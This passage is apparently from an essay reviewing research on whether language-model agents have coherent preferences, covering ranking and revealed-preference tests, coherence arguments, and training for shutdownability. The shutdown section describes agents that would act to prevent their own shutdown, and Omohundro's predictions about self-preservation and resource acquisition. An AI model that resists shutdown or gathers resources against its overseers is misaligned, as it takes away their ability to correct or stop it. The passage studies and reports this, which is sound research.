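| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
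| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

An asterisk marks an unreliable fit. Figures near 5 may also be unreliable, because the method became less accurate with five rankings when Chawla and colleagues tested it on artificial data.

A mixture of enough rankings can fit any set of choices, so the more important test is whether the mixture predicts held-out pairs. In most cases, it predicted them at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for the half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for the jokes and cities.

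Several rankings needn't mean several sets of values, because rankings can also differ through factual mistakes. Denver is the 19th-largest American city, but two of DeepSeek's rankings placed it third and its main ranking placed it 41st. On the car dilemmas, the rankings are easier to read as values. Gemma 4's only ranking favours saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. When Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to people's answers, the main ranking was similar to Gemma 4's and accounted for 59 per cent of choices. A ranking that favoured doctors and executives accounted for another 26 per cent.

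The mixture also leaves some inconsistency unexplained. On half-lives, OLMo 3 and both Gemma models needed only one ranking, yet their shortfalls were larger than those of DeepSeek, which needed four. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors affecting several comparisons at once could look like extra rankings.

Even where the mixture works well, it selects a ranking at random, with the same probabilities for every question, whereas the delivery agent's selector responds to the job sheet. So these results are evidence against a single ranking with simple random errors, but they don't show that particular contexts trigger particular rankings.

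### When no mixture fits

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found little evidence of several rankings. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using short descriptions of seven kinds of violation, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation made 12 sets of questions for each model, or 60 in all. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer instead of asking repeatedly.

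| Description of the choices | Sets that fit, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking, which the model follows at least half the time on every pair | 36 |
| One ranking, which the model follows at least 90 per cent of the time on every pair | 8 |
| Any mixture of consistent rankings | 13 |

The first figure is impressive because seven kinds of violation make 21 pairs, and if a model's majority choices were random, they would form a ranking only about once in 400 sets. These models tend to rank the violations, but their preferences are rarely strong.

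A mixture of rankings fits fewer sets than a single ranking does because it must match how often the model makes each choice, while a single ranking need only match the majority choices. Suppose a model picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent and A over C 60 per cent. The single ranking A, B, C matches all three majorities. In a mixture, the rankings with A above B would need a total chance of 90 per cent, as would those with B above C. Rankings with both would then have a total chance of at least 80 per cent, and all of them put A above C. The model picks A over C only 60 per cent of the time, so no mixture fits its choices.

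The same limit applies to Chawla and colleagues' mixtures, because a Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to drawing a ranking at random. Their mixtures could not have fitted the other 47 sets exactly. Their results show only that a mixture often predicts better than a single ranking, so this limit doesn't contradict them. The studies also used different models and questions.

Averaging may explain part of the difference. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, the averaged answers of four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Yet for at least three of them, this average ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. Chawla and colleagues also pooled answers over wordings and orders before fitting their mixtures, which could have made the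 answers look more like a mixture.

Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or how the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. For one set of questions, this moved physical harm from the worst violation in Grok's ranking to the second least bad. The models had no chance to reason before answering, so these results may not hold for models that reason first.

### Must next-word predictors break the axioms?

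The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that circular preferences follow from how language models work. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and answers accordingly. If someone asks which of two actions it prefers, it gives the answer most likely to follow the question, which may not name the action with the higher expected utility. Suppose its probabilities for four possible rankings of three actions are:

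- A, B, C: 40 per cent
- B, C, A: 20 per cent
- C, A, B: 20 per cent
- C, B, A: 20 per cent

The rankings with A above B add up to 60 per cent, as do those with B above C and those with C above A. A model that always gives its most likely answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it samples answers according to their probabilities, it will also give conflicting answers to the same question. A person who was unsure how much they valued the three actions could avoid both problems by averaging the possible values of each action and ranking the averages.

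Goldstein's argument assumes that the model's probabilities for different questions fit together, as they do here, and that the model is uncertain enough about the ranking. If a single ranking had a probability above 50 per cent, the model's choices would follow it in every comparison and could not form a circle. Goldstein thinks training on text favours uncertainty, because a model predicts varied text better by spreading its probability. But developers also train models to prefer some answers to others, which can concentrate the probability on one ranking. The near-perfect transitivity in Buchanan and Foster's experiment shows that a next-word predictor can come close to having one ranking, at least for portfolios. A single circle makes a model less than ideally rational, but it would barely reduce the accuracy of a forecast based on a utility function.

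### Spending a budget

Economists have another test, which uses purchases instead of paired comparisons. A shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals that they like the first at least as much as the second. Under the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), a shopper who has revealed that they like X at least as much as Y, either directly or through a chain of other bundles, must never buy Y when X would have cost less.

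Suppose a shopper spends £12 on each of two days:

| | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Purchase | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 5 oranges | £9 |
| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 5 apples, 2 oranges | £9 |

On each day, the shopper could have bought the other day's fruit and had £3 left, so these purchases violate GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that rises with the amount of each good fits them all. Afriat also proposed a measure of how serious a violation is. The measure is 1 for a consistent shopper and 0.75 for this one, because the conflict disappears if we count only alternatives that cost less than three-quarters of what the shopper spent.

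Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend in problems about risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average score for consistency with utility maximisation was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in similar experiments. The tests used fairly few budgets and only two goods per problem, and Andrews expects richer problems to be more demanding. Researchers have also tested moral choices in this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

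### Changing the context

A role in the prompt can act as a context. Andrews reports that assigning models roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced their compliance with GARP in a 2025 study by Wen. A role could also replace one utility function with another, and testing each role separately would not detect the change.

An instruction about mood can have a similar effect. In experiments by Tak and colleagues, a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, normally gambled if the average payout was higher than a guaranteed sum, and otherwise took the guaranteed sum. When prompted to feel fear, it hardly ever gambled, whatever the average payout. Strong emotional prompts only slightly reduced its compliance with the axioms. So the model can be fairly consistent within each mood and still treat the same gamble differently when the mood changes.

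In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and asked for prices in two ways, changing only the form of the question. In one form, they asked for the most the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. In the other, they showed two offers with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

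The two answers should agree. Suppose a model says that the person would pay up to $400 for one flight and $460 for another, and that the flights cost $300 and $350. The person would gain $100 from the first flight and $110 from the second, so they would prefer the second until its price rose by $10. The model should therefore answer $10 to the second question.

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and looked for the dollar values that best fitted all the averages. For five of the six models, no set of values fitted in any of the nine combinations of subject and person. The best fit was typically off by 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotel rooms. The models clearly favoured different offers under the two kinds of question in 2 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model.

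This resembles the preference reversals of people who choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so we don't know whether the models are more consistent than people. The models were also estimating someone else's preferences. Their answers could therefore reflect two imperfect methods of estimation rather than two sets of values, though the difference matters little to a traveller whose flight the model is booking.

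Goldstein suggests that we could treat the model in a single conversation as the agent, because it has access to its earlier answers and can keep to them. A new conversation would then contain a new agent. Each agent could be consistent, but two agents could still pay different prices with the same firm's money, as the urgent and routine dispatchers do.

### From choices to actions

A model's actions may also differ from the choices it makes when asked to rank outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with the seven models whose preferences they had measured. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, as entries in a competition. Zhou and Ackerman promised in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from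 the bottom third in the other. Three language-model judges compared the entries without seeing the promise.

If the fitted preferences worked as incentives, the models should have written better entries for outcomes they ranked highly. Those entries won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no different from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Zhou and Ackerman also compared other pairs of prompts:

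| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first prompt's entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

A utility maximiser might do equally good work for two outcomes if it valued both and had no reason to limit its effort. But then it would already be doing its best, and an appeal for more effort couldn't have improved its work. The models may not have believed that the sponsor existed, but the harmful outcomes count against this explanation, since they made the writing worse although they were just as hypothetical. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers probably train models to avoid, so the models may have been following a learned rule about harmful requests.

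The models may have a utility function that values carrying out instructions well and gives little weight to what a sponsor funds. In that case, their ranking of outcomes would be a poor guide to what they do. The ranking would itself be the product of a rule that applies when they are prompted to choose between two outcomes.

Measured preferences do sometimes predict behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Giving advice about donations is much closer to choosing between outcomes than writing an essay is. An agent that spends a firm's money does both kinds of work, since it may have to compare two routes explicitly but also spends money during tasks where nobody asks what it prefers.

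## Will training push agents towards a single utility function?

Language models come close to having a single utility function in some tests and fall well short in others. Later systems may come closer if there is a pressure towards coherence, meaning something in training, competition or the agent's own reasoning that makes coherent agents more likely than they would otherwise be. Such a pressure could exist even if the theorems prove nothing about capable agents.

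Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends this weaker claim against Rohin Shah's argument that any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace accepts that coherence alone doesn't rule out any behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely.

### How the pressure would work

Shah's twitching robot is coherent if it wants to make exactly those twitches. But if it has other preferences that conflict with each other, and it can notice the conflict and change itself, it probably will change, even though a utility function fitted its behaviour all along. Grace takes coherence to depend on an agent's behaviour together with its internal preferences.

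Grace's more realistic example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It pays $2 more for a version with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership no better than the first. A utility function could fit this behaviour, since the assistant might like accepting offers. But if it wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, its preference for the user having more money gives it a reason to change.

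According to Grace, pressure towards coherence could arise in three ways: agents may repair their own preferences, developers and selection processes may favour coherent agents, and coherent agents may win in competition. Others may have reason to change an agent that has no reason to change itself. Grace imagines an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days. If the agent really does see Tuesday's balls as a different good, it isn't incoherent and has no reason of its own to change. But its owner may value all red balls equally. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for one and the agent then pays $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together could have done better.

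The courier firm could have the same complaint about the delivery agent's two prices for an hour. If the firm values the hours equally, it has a reason to retrain the agent, whatever the agent prefers.

Grace doesn't know how strong these pressures are. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution haven't stopped people from violating independence in the Allais paradox. Grace also doubts that coherence arguments apply directly to a creature with nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. That doubt matters for agents that act from rules, because a rule triggered by the word "urgent" needn't contain any preference that could conflict with another rule. The pressure would then have to come from the agent's makers or rivals.

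### What competition rewards

Companies compete hard, and their boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce the same circle of preferences as the delivery agent's vote. Democracies compete too, and their preferences can change with each government. Bales points out that both do well anyway. Either nobody exploits them much, or their ways of deciding have benefits that outweigh the losses.

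He argues that resistance to money pumps is less useful than it seems. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and own the right goods to trade. Someone who can do all that can usually also exploit the agent by lying, making threats or using better knowledge of the stock market, and perfectly coherent preferences don't protect an agent from these methods.

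Making an agent consistent also has drawbacks. The effort could have gone into teaching it finance, and choosing consistently can take a lot of computation. A third drawback arises when an AI system designs its successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and builds a successor with the same preferences except that it prefers A to C, which makes them transitive. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, which is worse than C by the original system's preferences.

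Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh its benefits. He gives no figures, so this is a judgment, and it could change if exploiting AI agents became a business. He still expects a push towards approximate utility maximisation, mainly in situations an agent often meets, and especially where exploitation is a serious risk.

Bales's argument is weaker against wasted resources, because an agent can waste them without anyone exploiting it. He grants that ordinary events can lead an agent into a losing series of choices, but thinks this justifies only a limited immunity to such losses. Even that could be enough to change the delivery agent. If two courier firms bid for the same contracts, the one that pays the same price for every equally valuable hour can deliver more cheaply. Competition would then favour rules that share a price for time, but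 would do little to reconcile rules that use no scarce resource, such as those for the tone of letters. The resulting utility function would be about outcomes in the world, but only those that affect which firm survives.

### Coherent as far as we can tell

Yudkowsky's prediction is about what humans will be able to see. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* (2015), he gives the example of an agent whose circular preferences lead it to spend $150 on taxis between three cities and end up where it started. The agent or its programmers may notice the missing money without needing a theorem, or training may weaken whatever led to the loss.

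If we can predict a particular inconsistency, working it out can't take much computation. An agent much more capable than us could therefore find it too, and would remove it if the loss it caused justified the effort. So we shouldn't expect to be able to predict specific inconsistencies that cause such an agent large losses.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect agents to be perfectly coherent underneath. An agent might give a theorem a low probability, then think of a useful lemma and give a higher probability to the theorem and the lemma together. The two probabilities break the rules of probability theory. But the agent never held both opinions at once, and we would have trouble predicting such an inconsistency.

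He also lists loopholes. Some inconsistencies may be harmless. A system might become powerful because somebody ran a fixed algorithm on enormous computers and kept it from changing itself. Or training might make a system capable but fail to detect one kind of inconsistency, which the agent's own reasoning might also leave alone.

The last loophole could apply to the delivery agent if the firm scores urgent and routine jobs separately. Nothing in training would then compare the hour the agent bought for £18 with the hours it refused to buy for £5 each. This inconsistency is predictable and costs the firm money, but it will persist unless the agent itself adds up the firm's spending and prefers a lower total.

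If Yudkowsky is right, it is sensible to assume by default that a far more capable system will behave coherently when we try to predict it. We couldn't infer from this what the system's utility function was about. We also couldn't infer that the system contained one, since a very large and well-adjusted repertoire of rules could look just as coherent to us.

### Rewards for whole tasks

How reinforcement learning changes the agent's rules depends on what is rewarded. Suppose the firm gives the agent 10 points for each hour saved and takes off a point for each pound spent. On the day when it bought an urgent hour for £18 and refused three routine ones at £5 each, the agent would score −8, when it could have scored 15 by doing the opposite. Training on this score would lower the price limit for urgent jobs and raise the one for routine jobs until both were near £10.

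If the firm awarded 20 points for an urgent hour and 4 for a routine one, the present rules would already be optimal and training would not change them. In both cases the trained agent's choices would fit one utility function, because the firm's score put everything on one scale. But training adjusted the rules only for the situations it included, so the agent's choices may not fit that function in unfamiliar ones.

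Longer tasks connect more decisions to the same reward. An agent that runs the firm's deliveries for a month on one budget will do badly if it keeps changing its aim, or if one rule keeps spending money that another could use better. Developers want agents that can finish such tasks, so the pressure for consistency within a task should be strong, but it may be weak between tasks. An agent could spend weeks pursuing whatever aim its latest instruction gave it, without having a single preference ranking that applied across instructions. It would then have a repertoire of aims, and the instruction would select among them.

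Some evidence suggests that training in one area has effects outside it. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning for accurate forecasts also made the forecasts more consistent, although consistency was not rewarded. Developers also train chat models to prefer harmless tasks when they reply as an assistant. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) found that this preference also affects what the models predict a *user* will write. The effect is small or close to zero before that training, appears after it in several families of open models, and grows with model size.

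A preference trained in one role can therefore spread to another, so a developer can't assume that a model's rules will stay as separate as the delivery agent's. But Nguyen tracked only one preference. When two rules set different prices, spreading would make them conflict more often without determining which price the model uses.

### Errors on longer tasks

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by doing different things each time. They split a model's error into bias squared and variance, as in the comparison of simple rules with regression, but ran the same model repeatedly instead of training new ones. They then calculated

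error-incoherence = variance / total error

In that comparison, error-incoherence would be 0 for the crude rule, which always predicted 97, and 1 for the flexible method, which was right only on average.

Hägele and colleagues usually took at least 30 samples for each question or task. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length of reasoning. The answers with longer reasoning had much higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate.

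This comparison doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the greater variation. Short arguments may reach only one or two plausible answers to a question, while long arguments can reach several. Longer answers would then vary more because of the question itself.

As the Qwen3 models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks made smaller errors, but their bias fell faster than their variance, which means that size improved their aim at the right point more than it improved how reliably they moved towards it.

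Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts. Agents can't do this in many real tasks, such as sending a parcel. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases, but this effect was much smaller than the increase when a model happened to reason for longer than usual.

Critics objected, correctly, that this is a different sense of incoherence from the one in the coherence argument. An agent that goes round the same taxi loop every day has no variance, while a poker player who bluffs at random, as good play requires, has a lot. A model that is wrong once in a million attempts could have an error-incoherence of 1 and still pursue a goal very effectively. In a blog post on the work, Hägele and colleagues stress that they measure the composition of errors, not how often they occur.

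The delivery agent shows how the two senses differ. It always pays £18 to save an hour on an urgent delivery and always refuses to pay £5 to save an hour on a routine one, so its choices would not vary if the day were repeated. The choices of an agent with a single £10 limit would vary a lot if it sometimes misread toll signs. High variance could mean that an agent's selector is unstable and picks different rules on different runs, but it could just as well come from random slips while pursuing one goal. The study is therefore better evidence about how reliably 2025 models carried out long tasks than about how many utility functions they had.

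### When an agent examines its own rules

An agent may also notice that its rules conflict and try to reconcile them. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Someone who starts with separate convictions about honesty, fairness and kindness may come to care mainly about total welfare, and then lie whenever lying increases it.

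Ngo thinks the outcome depends on a balance between simplicity and conservatism, by which he means keeping the values one already has. Training favours simplicity to some extent, because neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions and developers often add penalties for complexity. It also favours conservatism to some extent, because it changes a network in small steps, which tends to preserve what is already there. People systematise their morals far more than their tastes in food. Ngo expects early human-level AI systems to systematise their values less than people do, because they have more capacity and data and so less need to simplify.

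Neither of the delivery agent's rules covers its first same-day job. The agent might decide that its two limits were both rough ways of keeping customers, and adopt keeping customers as its goal. That goal would determine how much it should pay to save an hour on a same-day job, and the agent might also pay £15 to save an hour for a routine customer who was about to leave. Or it might keep its two rules and add a third, "pay up to £12 on same-day jobs", which would make its list of rules longer without giving it a goal in the world.

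A commenter on Ngo's essay asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z for their own sake would replace them with W, a formula that generates all three, when W would be at most a useful shortcut. Ngo replied that the old values don't settle what to do when they conflict, and often leave it unclear what counts as, say, lying. He added that a capable mind would probably have ways to detect and correct parts of its thinking that don't make sense.

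His reply explains why an agent would want to settle such conflicts, but not why it would do so by simplifying. Another commenter pointed out that an agent can instead add an exception, such as "in this situation, rule X beats rule Y", and that experts' rules tend to become more specific and gain more exceptions as the experts learn. With enough exceptions, the rules might never conflict. A utility function might then fit them all, but it could be almost as long as the list of rules.

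Ngo also describes the reverse process. An AI system that wants resources in general might go through further training in which money is the only resource. Wanting only money would earn just as much reward, and the broader value could disappear if the narrower one were simpler. He calls the whole idea speculative.

### Penalising violations of the axioms

Developers could also train for coherence directly, using the penalties that Andrews proposes. These depend only on how far the model's answers to invented problems violate the axioms, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

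One of his penalties uses Afriat's measure, on which the shopper with the apples and oranges scored 0.75:

penalty = 1 − Afriat's measure

Suppose a model plays two roles at the courier firm. In each role, it has £40 a day to split between saving van hours and buying hours of telephone support.

| Role and day | Price of a van hour | Price of a support hour | Van hours bought | Support hours bought |
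|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent dispatcher, Monday | £8 | £4 | 4 | 2 |
| Urgent dispatcher, Tuesday | £4 | £8 | 8 | 1 |
| Routine dispatcher, Monday | £8 | £4 | 1 | 8 |
| Routine dispatcher, Tuesday | £4 | £8 | 2 | 4 |

On Tuesday the urgent dispatcher could have repeated Monday's purchase for £32, so it reveals that it likes Tuesday's purchase at least as much. On Monday, Tuesday's purchase would have cost £68, more than the dispatcher's budget, so Monday's choice doesn't contradict this preference. The routine dispatcher's choices are consistent for the same reason. Each role scores 1 and has a penalty of 0.

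The four purchases conflict if we treat them as one agent's. On Monday, the urgent dispatcher spent £40 when it could have bought the routine dispatcher's Tuesday purchase for £32. On Tuesday, the routine dispatcher spent £40 when it could have bought the urgent dispatcher's Monday purchase for £32. The conflict disappears only if we ignore alternatives that cost 80 per cent or more of what the agent spent, so the score is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2. These two purchases cost £80 in total, and the firm could have had the same hours for £64 by swapping their days.

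The penalty shrinks gradually as the purchases become more consistent, so training rewards even partial improvement. Afriat's measure can miss a violation when an alternative costs exactly as much as what the agent bought, but Andrews proves that this almost never happens if the tester draws prices at random. He also proposes describing the same problem in several ways and counting a violation if the rewording makes the model's choices inconsistent.

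Both dispatchers would pass Andrews's tests, which check consistency only within a role because the axioms apply to a single decision-maker. A model that plays a cautious pensioner and then a gambler ought to choose differently in each role. But a developer who wanted to prevent the £16 loss would have to test the dispatchers together, and the axioms don't determine which roles belong to one agent.

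With Andrews's tests, a model could therefore end up with a separate utility function for each role, which would still be a repertoire, though a tidier one. Pooled tests would push it towards one function for all the roles that share a budget. The penalty would not determine what the model valued in either case. Andrews warns that a model could satisfy every axiom and have a terrible utility function, so developers would still need other training methods.

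### Training agents to have gaps

Other researchers train agents to have incomplete preferences so that the agents won't resist being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarises Thornley's earlier argument that an agent will choose to prevent its shutdown if it expects to do more good while running, given conditions such as transitive preferences and backward induction.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes that agents should have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. For example, a delivery agent that will be shut down at noon would prefer making ten deliveries to making nine. It would have no preference between a shutdown at noon and one at six, and adding a delivery to either option wouldn't create a preference, which makes this a preferential gap. Thornley proves that an agent with such gaps, if it also meets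 other conditions, is neutral, meaning that it won't give anything up to make one length more likely than another.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues, in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train for this with a reward that shrinks each time the agent repeats a length in the same task. In a simplified version, a perfect run earns 1 point, and each repeat of a length multiplies the reward by 0.9. Four long runs earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 3.4 points, while two long runs and two short ones earn 1 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.9, or 3.8. An agent that can't remember its earlier runs does best by working well at every length and choosing the length at random.

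That work used very simple agents. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues applied the method to neural networks trained by reinforcement learning and to language models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Cullen and colleagues report that the networks were more useful on new tasks than networks trained with an ordinary reward, by 11 per cent with one standard learning algorithm and 17 per cent with another. The language models became highly neutral, and their usefulness stayed close to the maximum.

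Cullen and colleagues then gave four language models a kind of choice that wasn't in their training, in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. The models did so 5 to 20 percentage points less often than after ordinary fine-tuning, and 17 to 27 points less often when influencing shutdown brought only a small benefit.

These researchers rewarded neutrality directly, so their results don't show whether ordinary training closes gaps or leaves them open. The models were also small by current standards. But the trained agents did not become less useful, which is evidence against the coherence argument's implication that gaps make an agent much less competent. Training can therefore push agents towards a single utility function or away from one, depending on what developers reward.

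### What would the utility function be about?

Grace expects agents that become more coherent to also become more goal-directed. Two people sharing a car who want to go to different places and keep taking turns at the wheel won't get far in any direction. Once they agree on a destination, they can get much further on the same fuel. Likewise, an agent that stops working against itself should have more effect on whatever it cares about.

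This seems right for an agent whose rules already aim at outcomes. But a repertoire can also become consistent without acquiring an aim. Two delivery agents might make the same choice at every toll on their firm's present routes. One values on-time delivery and having money left over. The other decides which tolls to pay using a consistent set of prices attached to words on the job sheet. Suppose the firm can now rent a depot across the river, which would make most of the tolls unnecessary. The first agent has a reason to recommend the depot if it saves enough. The second will keep paying tolls because it has no price for depots.

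Rewards for long tasks and competition both favour the first agent if such opportunities come up often, because an agent that takes them will do better. If they are rare, both agents will do about equally well and either could survive. A penalty for violating the axioms favours neither, because both choose consistently at the tolls. Reflection could lead to either one, depending on whether the agent looks for the purpose behind its rules or just adds exceptions.

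Even a utility function about outcomes could be narrow. Omohundro's chess robot has a utility function that Bales calls broadly scoped, because it counts games won at any time and place. A delivery agent that cared only about today's parcels would have much less use for extra hardware or a longer operating life. Omohundro's predictions about self-preservation and resource acquisition therefore depend on how far into the future an agent's preferences extend, and making its choices consistent doesn't by itself extend them.
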